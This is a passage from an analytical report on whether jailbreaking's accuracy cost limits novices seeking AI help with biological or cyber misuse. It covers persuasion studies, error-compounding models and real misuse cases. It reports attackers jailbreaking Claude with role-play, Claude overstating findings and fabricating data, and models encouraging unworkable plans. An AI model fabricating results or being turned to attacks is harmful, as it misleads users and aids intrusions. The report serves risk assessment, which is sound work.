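Jones and colleagues expected true arguments to be more persuasive than false ones, but found this only when students had felt sure of their own answers. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the assistant were persuaded 84% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 57% of the time when it argued for a false one. On the questions they were least sure about, there was no detectable difference. This is probably because people need some knowledge of a subject to notice that an argument about it is false. A novice seeking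 help with unfamiliar biology is in the same position as the unsure students.

Explanations also made students more likely to accept bad advice. In the third experiment, students who received only a one-line message stating the supposed answer adopted it 17% of the time, compared with 42% for students who had a conversation. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so novices would usually see errors in this more persuasive form.

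This experiment probably overstates the problem. A jailbroken model makes mistakes but isn't normally set up to defend them. The students also couldn't look anything up, had little at stake, and in the first experiment talked for just over a minute on average. A person planning something serious would have more time and more reason to check. However, most students have some intuitions about everyday physics, while a novice may have none about virology.

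### Does training in the field help?

Experienced people rely on AI less, which doesn't always improve their results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored, on teaching decisions. The novices followed the AI's suggestions more often, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, with novices following even poor advice and experts discounting advice that was better than their own judgment.

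If this holds for misuse, a jailbreak that makes a model inaccurate would hurt novices more than experts, because experts tend to discount the model's advice. That habit also makes experts gain less from an accurate model, so a jailbreak that barely reduces accuracy would favour novices, who are more likely to defer to the model. But tutoring is very different from laboratory biology, and neither paper tested jailbroken models.

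People who know a field may still miss errors about an unfamiliar part of it. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 people with graduate training in biology had an hour to assess a hypothetical biological risk. The experiment took place shortly before the first detailed public report on that risk. Ten participants used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two used only the web. The AI users averaged 28.5 out of 100 and the other two averaged 43.5, but the difference is not significant with so few people. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 under the same marking scheme.

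The AI users most often went wrong by accepting one mistaken claim from the model, which led them to overlook several other considerations. Esvelt, who had helped write the report and knew the answer, used the same model to get a better summary, which scored 80. He tried not to give it any hints, but he asked it for examples and told it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. The participants mostly seem to have accepted its first answers.

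This was a small case study on an unusually difficult topic. Everyone who wrote the report had at first doubted that the risk was real, so the model's mistake matched what a well-informed biologist would probably have thought. Esvelt may also have unintentionally steered the model, and another copy of the same model graded the answers. Still, the participants missed the mistake despite having far more training than the novices in most uplift studies.

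Even people who see more than one possible answer may not choose well between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing these answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but did not meaningfully help them on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, which suggests that the answers had pulled people towards the model's mistakes.

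### Do wrong answers sound less sure?

In ordinary use, models mostly don't sound hesitant when they are wrong, so novices usually can't rely on hesitation as a warning. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six developers to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a rating, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more, and only 15 were below 50. Some models' ratings were more informative than others. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all of its answers in the top band, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

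Comparing the confidence of two models can also be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task in its title. Their average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88, and three were more confident when wrong than when right. Confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. A novice who trusted the more confident of two models would often be choosing one that sounds confident whether or not it is right.

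No public study appears to have measured whether jailbroken answers sound less confident than normal ones. In one of their ten prompting styles, Zhu and colleagues had models rate their own confidence, but to encourage careful reasoning, not to study the ratings. The nearest evidence comes from earlier results on rewriting attacks. The answers scored well when Souly and colleagues rated how convincing they were, but badly when Nikolić and colleagues checked whether they were right. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a jailbroken answer can stay convincing while becoming much less accurate.

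A model that can't decode a disguised question may return a garbled reply, which any novice would recognize as a failure. As models get better at decoding, such replies should become rarer, and more of the remaining errors will probably be reasoning mistakes in fluent answers. If so, newer models would make fewer errors under a jailbreak, but a larger share of them would be hard to spot.

Researchers could settle much of this with simple experiments. They could ask a model harmless questions with known answers, with and without a jailbreak, and check whether its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy. They could also show novices both sets of answers and ask which ones they would trust.

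### Checking without expertise

In the news article *Bio hazards* (2026), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, says that people who need a model's help won't know when it is giving them bad advice. This is a little too strong, because people often check things they don't fully understand. A traveller who can't read a map can still ask two strangers for directions and see whether they agree. How well such checks work depends on where the errors come from.

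**Comparing sources.** Checking a model's answer against the internet works best for a plain fact that reliable sources state clearly. It works less well when the answer depends on the user's own situation, which no page may address, or when the user can't tell which of several pages applies. The biologists in Esvelt's experiment could search the web, and most still missed what the model had missed. But the highest scorer had drawn on both the 2010 article and an encyclopaedia entry, so reading elsewhere probably helped at least one of them. Sources can also share an error, if one copied it from another or if the model learned it from the pages the user is consulting.

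**Asking a second model.** When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and even a complete novice can see that. Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two models each have a chance *p* of choosing the right answer from four options, and make their mistakes independently and at random. The chance that an answer they agree on is right is then:

*p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 3)

If each model is right 60% of the time, an answer they agree on has an 87% chance of being right, and comparing their answers takes no expertise. If a jailbreak reduces each model's accuracy to 40%, that chance falls to 57%, and the models agree on 28% of the questions instead of 41%. The jailbreak would therefore also weaken one of the simplest ways of checking answers.

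The calculation also assumes that the models make errors independently, which is optimistic. If both models always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything, and the user would learn nothing from their agreement. Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text. A jailbreak could add to the problem by changing the meaning of the question, since two models might then both give a good answer to the wrong question and appear to confirm each other. How often different models make the same mistake on biology questions is unknown, because none of the studies above measured it.

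A novice could also ask a second model to judge the first one's answer instead of producing its own. Nikolić and colleagues point out that this is circular, because it assumes the judge has the expertise that is in doubt. The 2024 models that Yan and colleagues tested were poor judges, though newer ones may well be better. A commercial model may also refuse to assess a harmful answer, and the user would then have to jailbreak it too, which introduces more errors.

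Asking the same model to check its own answer is even less reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. They were less confident when an answer appeared to come from the user. For some wrong answers, a model's confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared to come from the user, but as high as 60% when it appeared to come from the model.

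That scepticism may not extend to open-ended planning. According to *Bio hazards*, Anthropic's evaluators found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the company's models often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. Pressing a model to reconsider also works only if the model is able to reach the right answer. Esvelt's repeated questions led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason well, but a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept giving its wrong answer.

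Many novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues chose the wrong DNA pieces even though they could consult several models. Either they didn't compare the models' advice, or comparing it didn't reveal the error. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". He said newer models seem less prone to this.

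A failed attempt can give novices evidence that an AI's answer is wrong without relying on any source or model. Jones and colleagues showed that such feedback can work quickly. Among students who were sure of a correct answer, only 21% gave it up for the advice of an assistant that feedback had shown to be wrong four times, compared with 48% of those who had received no feedback. However, the students learned the right answer within moments and knew that the assistant was to blame if its advice was wrong. Outside an experiment, they note, feedback is often late, vague, or mixed up with other causes. Laboratory work has all of these problems, which may be why AI users in the trial by Hong and colleagues came to trust the models less but often kept using the wrong DNA pieces.

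Feedback can also make people trust a model too much. After an assistant had answered four questions correctly, 38% of the students who were sure of a correct answer and had received no feedback abandoned it for the assistant's answer. That rose to 67% among those who had received feedback confirming that the assistant was right each time. A jailbroken model could build the same kind of trust by answering simple factual questions correctly at the start of a project. The novice would then be least likely to question it on the later steps that need the most reasoning, where jailbreaks tend to reduce accuracy the most.

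## How does a small loss of accuracy affect a long task?

If every step of a ten-step task must be right, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole task only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A small loss of accuracy at each step can become a large loss over the whole task, unless the person catches errors along the way. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how lost accuracy and error-catching combine, but it does not describe any real process or estimate real risk.

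Researchers have modelled both AI agents' tasks and biological attacks as a series of steps that must all succeed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) applied a similar model to biological attacks, treating the steps as independent. In that model, people with few resources greatly outnumber powerful groups but are less likely to be behind an attack, because so few of them complete every step. Which group is the more likely source can change quickly if the number of steps falls.

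### The model

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and each attempt at a step is right with probability *p*. When an attempt is wrong, the person notices with probability *d* and tries the step again. An unnoticed error ruins the task.

Let *s* be the chance that a step ends up right. Either the first attempt is right, or it is wrong and the person notices, in which case they are back where they started with the same chance *s*:

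*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *s*

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*)

The chance of completing the whole task is *s* to the power *n*. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula that also accounts for checks that reject correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 2% for the strongest model under the best attack, 7.7% for that model on average, and 33.1% for the weakest model. The table applies these losses to a ten-step task with a normal accuracy of 90% per step, which lowers the accuracy of each step to about 88%, 83% and 60%, respectively.

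| Errors the person notices | No loss | 2% loss | 7.7% loss | 33.1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 28% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Half | 58% | 52% | 38% | 6% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 88% | 82% | 53% |

A 7.7% loss of accuracy cuts the chance of success by more than half for someone who notices no errors, but by only about 9% for someone who notices nine in ten. Noticing errors can matter more than the accuracy lost to the jailbreak. A person who notices nine in ten does better with the 33.1% loss than a person who notices none does with no loss.

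The accuracy cost and the inability to check multiply each other, which is easiest to see in the odds that a step ends in an unnoticed error:

odds of an unnoticed error = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (1 − *d*)

The 33.1% loss makes these odds about six times higher, and noticing nine errors in ten makes them ten times lower.

Compounding magnifies the benefit of AI as well as the effect of the accuracy lost to a jailbreak. Suppose a novice with only the internet gets 70% of the steps right and notices no errors, and so completes a ten-step task about 3% of the time. A model that gets 90% of the steps right would still raise that chance more than fivefold, to 16%, after a jailbreak reduces its accuracy by 7.7%. The jailbreak erases the benefit only if it lowers the model's accuracy by more than 22% (1 − 0.7 ÷ 0.9). This threshold doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a longer task can't by itself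 make a jailbroken model worse than the internet.

That changes if novices notice fewer of the model's errors than of their own. If the same novice caught half the errors made with the internet but none of the model's, the chance of success with the internet would be 14%, almost as high as with the jailbroken model. Such a difference in noticing errors is plausible, since students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues accepted bad advice more often when a chatbot explained it.

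### Do real errors compound like this?

In at least one test, small errors compounded over a long task roughly as simple multiplication predicts. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. The model got about 4.9% of the steps wrong, so it should have completed about 45% of the chains. It completed 51 out of 100. When a program checked the work every four steps and sent the model back after a mistake, only 1 of another 100 chains failed. But a program could check these calculations perfectly, so they are close to a best case for catching errors.

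The error rate in that experiment also varied sharply from step to step, whereas the model above gives every step the same difficulty. For the same average reliability, uneven steps make a task harder to complete. If nine steps are 98% reliable and one is 18% reliable, the average is 90%, but the chance of completing all ten is 15%, compared with 35% if every step were 90% reliable. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the hardest step is the main limit on what people can do. A jailbreak that mostly damages the step needing the most reasoning could therefore lower the chance of success more than its average accuracy cost suggests, which strengthens the argument.

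Differences in accuracy between whole tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of all projects and 80% of the steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy is again 90%, but it completes 55% of the projects, compared with 35% if errors were spread evenly. Real errors seem to cluster like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in METR's tests of AI agents, repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Clustering makes success on long tasks more likely than the table implies, but it makes retries less useful, because a model that has failed at a task once is likely to fail at it again.

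It is less clear whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. Ord had assumed that the risk was constant, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that new analysis had convinced him it falls over time. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than simple compounding predicts. Zhao later showed that the evidence can't establish that the risk falls, because success rates would follow the same curve if some tasks were harder than others and the risk within each task were constant or even rising.

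Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so it is probably a smaller concern with current models.

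Compounding could also explain why Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on agentic tasks than on single questions. An 8% to 15% loss per step, as on single questions, would compound to the 40% average loss on agentic tasks over three to six unchecked steps. This explanation is untested, and at least some of the loss had another cause. Their strongest attack did much more damage on the agentic tasks, which they attribute to interference with the task's instructions.

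### Obvious and silent failures

A single value for *d* doesn't show that failures are easier to notice at some steps than at others. Some failures are obvious, so the person knows to try again, but others produce a result that looks normal, and the person carries on.

Suppose people always notice errors at some steps of a task and never notice them at others, the "silent" steps. If they can retry as often as they like, they will eventually get every other step right, so only the silent steps can make the task fail. If one of ten steps is silent, the chance of success is 90% with no loss of accuracy, 83% with a 7.7% loss and 60% with a 33.1% loss. If three are silent, the chances are 73%, 57% and 22%. The length of a task therefore offers little protection if nearly all of its failures are obvious, and even a short task can be hard if most of its failures are silent.

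Many failures are obvious only at the end, as a wrong choice of DNA pieces could be in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If a person can test only the final result of ten steps, and has to start again whenever it fails, the average number of full attempts needed is:

attempts = 1 ÷ *p*¹⁰

The person would need about 3 attempts at the whole task with no loss of accuracy, 6 with a 7.7% loss and 160 with a 33.1% loss. If they could test each step perfectly as they went, they would need only about 17 single steps in total with the 33.1% loss, compared with 11 without it. A large loss of accuracy is therefore a much greater obstacle when feedback comes late, even if the person is certain to notice the failure eventually.

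AI agents also depend on feedback. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents had become much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled when they got no clear feedback. Handing a project to an agent would therefore help a novice least where failures produce no visible sign.

### The limits of retrying

The table assumes unlimited retries, but retries take time and may use up materials, so a real person might have to stop. If each step allows only one retry, someone who notices nine errors in ten succeeds 83% of the time with no loss of accuracy, 65% with a 7.7% loss and 13% with a 33.1% loss. With unlimited retries, the success rate at a 33.1% loss was 53%. Scarce time or materials strengthen the argument that lost accuracy limits what novices can gain, especially when the loss is large.

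Even unlimited retries can't remove errors that a check misses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that could keep rewriting a program until it passed a limited set of tests. Among the programs that passed, those from weaker models failed more thorough tests more often. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

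We would expect this even if the tests caught the same share of every model's errors, because a weaker model makes more errors for the tests to miss. But Stroebl and colleagues suspect that a weaker model's errors are also more likely to be ones the tests miss. If something similar is true of jailbroken models, *d* would fall along with *p*, and the loss of accuracy would do more damage than the table shows.

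A novice could also ask a second model to check each step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one model, checking answers to a set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With a checker that had these error rates, the chance of completing ten steps would be 65% with no loss of accuracy, 46% with a 7.7% loss and 10% with a 33.1% loss.

A stricter checker would do much better if steps are easy to retry. A model built for grading mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers, although it also rejected 39.2% of right ones. With those error rates, the success rates would be 96%, 94% and 81%, but the ten steps would take roughly 18 to 27 attempts in total. Neither checker was tested on biology, and these estimates are probably too optimistic because the wrong answers in the mathematics test were artificial and may have been easier to catch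 than natural mistakes.

Another option that takes no expertise is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) got a small model through more than a million steps of a puzzle without a mistake by using voting and discarding suspicious answers. Errors therefore don't have to compound over a long task. But voting works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and the puzzle consisted of simple moves with fixed rules. If a jailbreak leads a model to make the same mistake every time, voting won't correct it.

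### How much of the task depends on the model?

The accuracy losses in the table come from multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to the reliability of a step in a real project. This matters most when the steps are easy. Sinha and colleagues calculate the length of task that a model can complete half the time as:

number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

Small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do, and small losses can shorten them just as much. A model that is right 99% of the time could complete about 69 steps, but after a 7.7% loss it could complete fewer than 8. However, a jailbreak that lowers accuracy by 7.7% on difficult exam questions may lower it much less on steps that the model almost always gets right. Applying the same percentage to every step could greatly exaggerate the protection against misuse.

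*p* should measure how often the person gets a step right, not how often the model does. Novices often scored well below the models they were using, so they may fail many steps with or without a jailbreak. On a 50-step task, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time and notices no errors succeeds only 0.5% of the time, even with an unrestricted model. The task's difficulty is then enough protection, and the accuracy lost to a jailbreak can lower the success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

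Some steps may not need AI, because the person already knows how to do them or can follow a video. If only three of the ten steps depend on the model, and the person notices no errors, a 7.7% loss lowers the chance of success from 35% to 27%, compared with 16% if all ten steps depend on it. A 33.1% loss lowers the chance to 10% if three steps depend on the model, compared with 0.6% if all ten do. The argument therefore gets weaker as fewer steps need the model.

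These figures are for one person making one attempt. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which describes a method for estimating the risk of cyberattacks, treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds. If ten people who notice no errors each tried the ten-step task independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99% with no loss of accuracy, 82% with a 7.7% loss and 6% with a 33.1% loss. The 7.7% loss would more than halve one person's chance of success but reduce the chance that someone in the group succeeds by less than a fifth.

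## Is computer misuse different, because code can be tested by running it?

A novice who runs a faulty program often finds out within seconds, whereas one who follows bad advice in a laboratory may not find out for days and may never learn what went wrong. The faulty program stops and prints an error message, which the novice can paste back to the model without understanding it. The model suggests a correction, the novice runs the program again, and they repeat this until it works.

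This automatic feedback can replace some of the expertise that a novice lacks. It weakens the claim that novices can't detect a jailbroken model's errors, because running the code reveals many of them. It also makes retrying easy, so a less accurate model may only need more attempts. An AI agent can run the code and read the error messages itself, so the user may not have to do either.

### Errors that running the code does not reveal

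A program can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a criminal or very small group whose AI-written tools did their immediate job but failed in unusual cases. The attacker also made a mistake that triggers no error message, leaving attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators found them.

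Models also make claims that nobody has tested yet. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30% when it used three leading models to look for flaws in its products. The rate fell after the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. The lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program, said that Claude Mythos had found one minor bug in curl's code, along with several false positives. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote that leading models' claims about flaws are fluent and plausible but "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

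These complaints come from defenders, who have to review every report they receive. Someone who can try each suggestion is better off. If three in ten are wrong, trying them all wastes some time but takes little expertise.

An agent that falsely reports success is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", so the attackers had to check its results carefully. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

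One of its two examples would be easier for a novice to catch than the other. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, which anyone would discover on trying to use them. It also presented publicly available information as an important discovery, which a person would recognise only if they knew something about the subject or at least thought to search for it.

The false claims were probably ordinary errors, like much of the bad advice in the laboratory trial. Companies using models legitimately have had similar trouble. The attackers had used a role-play jailbreak, but Anthropic did not compare Claude's work with what it would have produced without one, so the jailbreak's effect on accuracy is unknown.

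### Trials with novices

In controlled trials, novices using AI have made small or uncertain gains on hacking exercises, which suggests that automatic feedback is not enough to replace expertise.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) reports a Meta study of 62 staff volunteers, half of them security experts. Each person spent an hour on a hacking exercise without a language model and then an hour with Llama 3 405B. The model did not significantly raise success rates, though novices may have benefited slightly. The design was weak because everyone used the model second and could have improved through practice. Results also varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect.

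RAND ran a stronger test after AISI commissioned it to study attackers below expert level. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had more technical experience. They had eight hours to attempt simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Those assigned to AI could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

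On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. But the estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

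AI helped novices most with the first tasks in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at everything that followed. Participants could see whether their commands worked and could ask a chatbot what to do next, yet they still got stuck on the harder attacks, which suggests that feedback wasn't enough by itself.

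The models' safeguards probably hindered some of the AI users. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial had no group with unrestricted models, so it can't show how much the refusals hindered people or whether the answers they eventually got were worse.

Some evidence also comes from defensive work. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people tried to identify fraudulent emails and 24 tried to identify intrusions into a network. With AI, the first group raised fewer false alarms and the second missed fewer attacks. Participants also did better when they later worked alone, so some had probably learned from the model. However, recognising an attack is a different skill from carrying one out.

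Reports on NeuroGrid, a large commercial competition, appear to contradict each other about who benefits from AI. The competition ran for 72 hours, and the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same event.

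A team's rank in the competition depends partly on whether it used AI, so a low-ranked team isn't necessarily inexperienced. Teams also chose whether to enter with agents, and those that did may already have been more capable or more committed. The competition is therefore poor evidence about whether AI helps novices.

### How people used AI in a 24-hour competition

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) records how people used AI while hacking. The researchers held a 24-hour "capture the flag" contest at a university, in which competitors looked for a piece of text (the flag) hidden in each of 17 challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and had access to an assistant that ran Claude models. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages and surveyed participants before and after the contest.

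Most participants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand the AI's code or commands before running them, but they typically ran them at once and pasted back the result. The median time between a suggestion and the pasted result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the logs and concluded that these users were little more than a link between the AI and the computer.

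This worked badly on hard challenges. Users who knew little about security often gave the model too little information at the start, then kept refining an approach that could never have worked. They could see from an error message that the latest attempt had failed, but not that the whole approach was wrong. Someone who knew more could suggest a different approach or notice an important detail.

Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked the model to solve the whole challenge, hoping that one of its answers would be right. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. The teams could check each answer perfectly by submitting the flag, so they failed because the model rarely produced a right one. They usually made the repeated requests in one conversation, where earlier failures may have influenced later answers.

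Among participants who knew little about security, those experienced with AI did better. 64% of them achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one challenge or none. But the researchers measured experience with AI by how many security challenges people had already solved with it, so the more experienced group had practised this kind of task and weren't complete novices.

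One participant with no security experience solved several challenges, mainly by asking the model to explain things and using the explanations in later requests. The participant said that not knowing what to ask was the hardest part.

The study doesn't measure uplift, because everyone in it could use AI. Individual scores may also include teammates' work. The study is mainly useful for showing how novices can receive instant feedback and still fail.

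### One novice over a year

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single computer science student for almost a year. She had worked in IT for about six years but had never tried hacking. After practising on other challenges with an AI agent, she attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the researchers compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had attempted them. The agent mostly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

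| Challenge difficulty | Competitors who solved it | Student | Average time, competitors | Time, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 89% of 18 | Solved | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Easy (web) | 100% of 7 | Solved | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Easy (miscellaneous) | 100% of 10 | Solved | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| Medium | 25% of 4 | Not solved | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Hard | 50% of 4 | Solved | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

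She made between about two and nine times as many attempts at each challenge as the average competitor but spent less time on each attempt, as we would expect from someone who relies on feedback that is easy to get instead of knowledge. She solved four challenges this way, but did not solve the medium one after 20 attempts over 10 hours. On the beginner challenge, the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so she had to do part of the work by hand, and a person without her technical background might have stopped there.

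One person's results can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. We also don't know how many challenges this student would have solved without AI. Nearly everyone in the survey who tried the three easier challenges had solved them, and only four people reported on each of the other two. Most of the competitors had also used AI in their work, so we can't learn from their results how people do without it. The student was also one of the paper's two authors. Schachner and Wachter caution against generalising to people without technical training.

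### Misuse outside the laboratory

Exercises can't show whether people succeed against real targets. AI developers and security companies see some actual misuse and have described it in more detail since 2025. The table includes the two cases already mentioned and adds others from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

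| Who | Reported by | Outcome | Skill and dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in the UK | Anthropic, August 2025 | Advertised ransomware for $400 to $1,200 | Apparently couldn't build or fix it alone |
| North Korean IT workers | Anthropic, August 2025 | Got and kept remote jobs under false identities | Apparently couldn't write basic code alone |
| Data extortionist | Anthropic, August 2025 | May have affected at least 17 organisations in a month | AI helped carry out and direct the attacks; own skill unclear |
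| Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic, November 2025 | Targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | Well resourced; AI did 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Russian-speaking criminal or small group | AWS, February 2026 | Broke into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Low to medium skill; relied on AI throughout |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic, September 2026 | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Worked alone with AI agents; own skill unclear |
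| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Anthropic, September 2026 | Targeted about 50 organisations | Trained in computing; AI ran much of the work |

The ransomware seller and the IT workers are the best examples of people who could not have done the work alone. Anthropic inferred this from what they asked Claude. The inference is convincing for the IT workers because some of their questions were so basic. It is less certain for the ransomware seller, since asking for help doesn't prove that a person is incapable. Anthropic considered the ransomware capable, but its account mentions no victims, so we don't know how well it worked for its buyers.

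The IT workers also got feedback that most criminals lack, because their employers reviewed their code. They could use Claude to understand and answer the reviewers' comments, so experts at the companies they were deceiving in effect helped to correct the AI's mistakes.

In early 2026, the attacker that AWS investigated broke into hundreds of devices despite having limited skill, because the owners had left basic security weaknesses and there were many other targets to try when an attack failed. AI produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't work out why an attempt had failed or adapt when a target differed from the plan, so nearly everything beyond the most straightforward attacks failed.

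In the biology tasks, someone following a laboratory procedure has to solve the particular problem that is blocking it, but a criminal who doesn't care which organisation to attack can abandon a difficult target and look for an easier one. Even a model with a high error rate may be useful enough for that. Someone who wants to attack one well-defended organisation doesn't have the same advantage.

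For skilled groups, AI mostly saved labour. In one sequence from the Chinese state-sponsored campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. That arrangement depends on a reviewer who can recognise a false claim, so it is stronger evidence of how much an expert team can delegate than of what a novice could do with the same tools.

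Some people doubted Anthropic's account of this campaign. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, so some caution is reasonable. But Anthropic's statement that Claude invented results is one of the more credible parts of its account, since a company trying to exaggerate its model's abilities would have little reason to include it.

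By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases better support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can now do work that used to take a skilled team. Several of the attackers had relevant skills. The two students were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The hacktivist directed the building of custom tools and a large searchable database of stolen personal information, which suggests some technical ability.

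However, Anthropic found that members of one criminal network often may not have understood the systems they had entered, and left the details to AI. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

These reports can't show how often novices succeed. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. The company also can't observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

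### Does the user's skill still matter when an agent does the work?

The strongest evidence that the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking may not limit novices in computer misuse comes from a follow-up to the RAND trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including those that almost no participant had finished in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of computer security, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding.

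This wasn't a trial of novices, since the researchers ran the agent. In at least one case, a model also built on progress another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. But the results are so far above what people achieved with chatbots that these problems are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

Newer models and the switch from chatbots to agents could both have contributed. Tang and colleagues' competition helps separate the two, because they also ran agents on the models their participants had used. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. On these tasks, people with little expertise may have got less from the models than the models could have achieved alone, as often happened in the written biology study.

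Expert help still improved the result. The agent's developers gave it occasional guidance on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them, which would have put it in first place. In one case, the agent had kept trying to run a program that could not work in its environment. A person with relevant experience recognised the problem and told it to examine the program's code instead. A novice might have let it keep trying until the money ran out.

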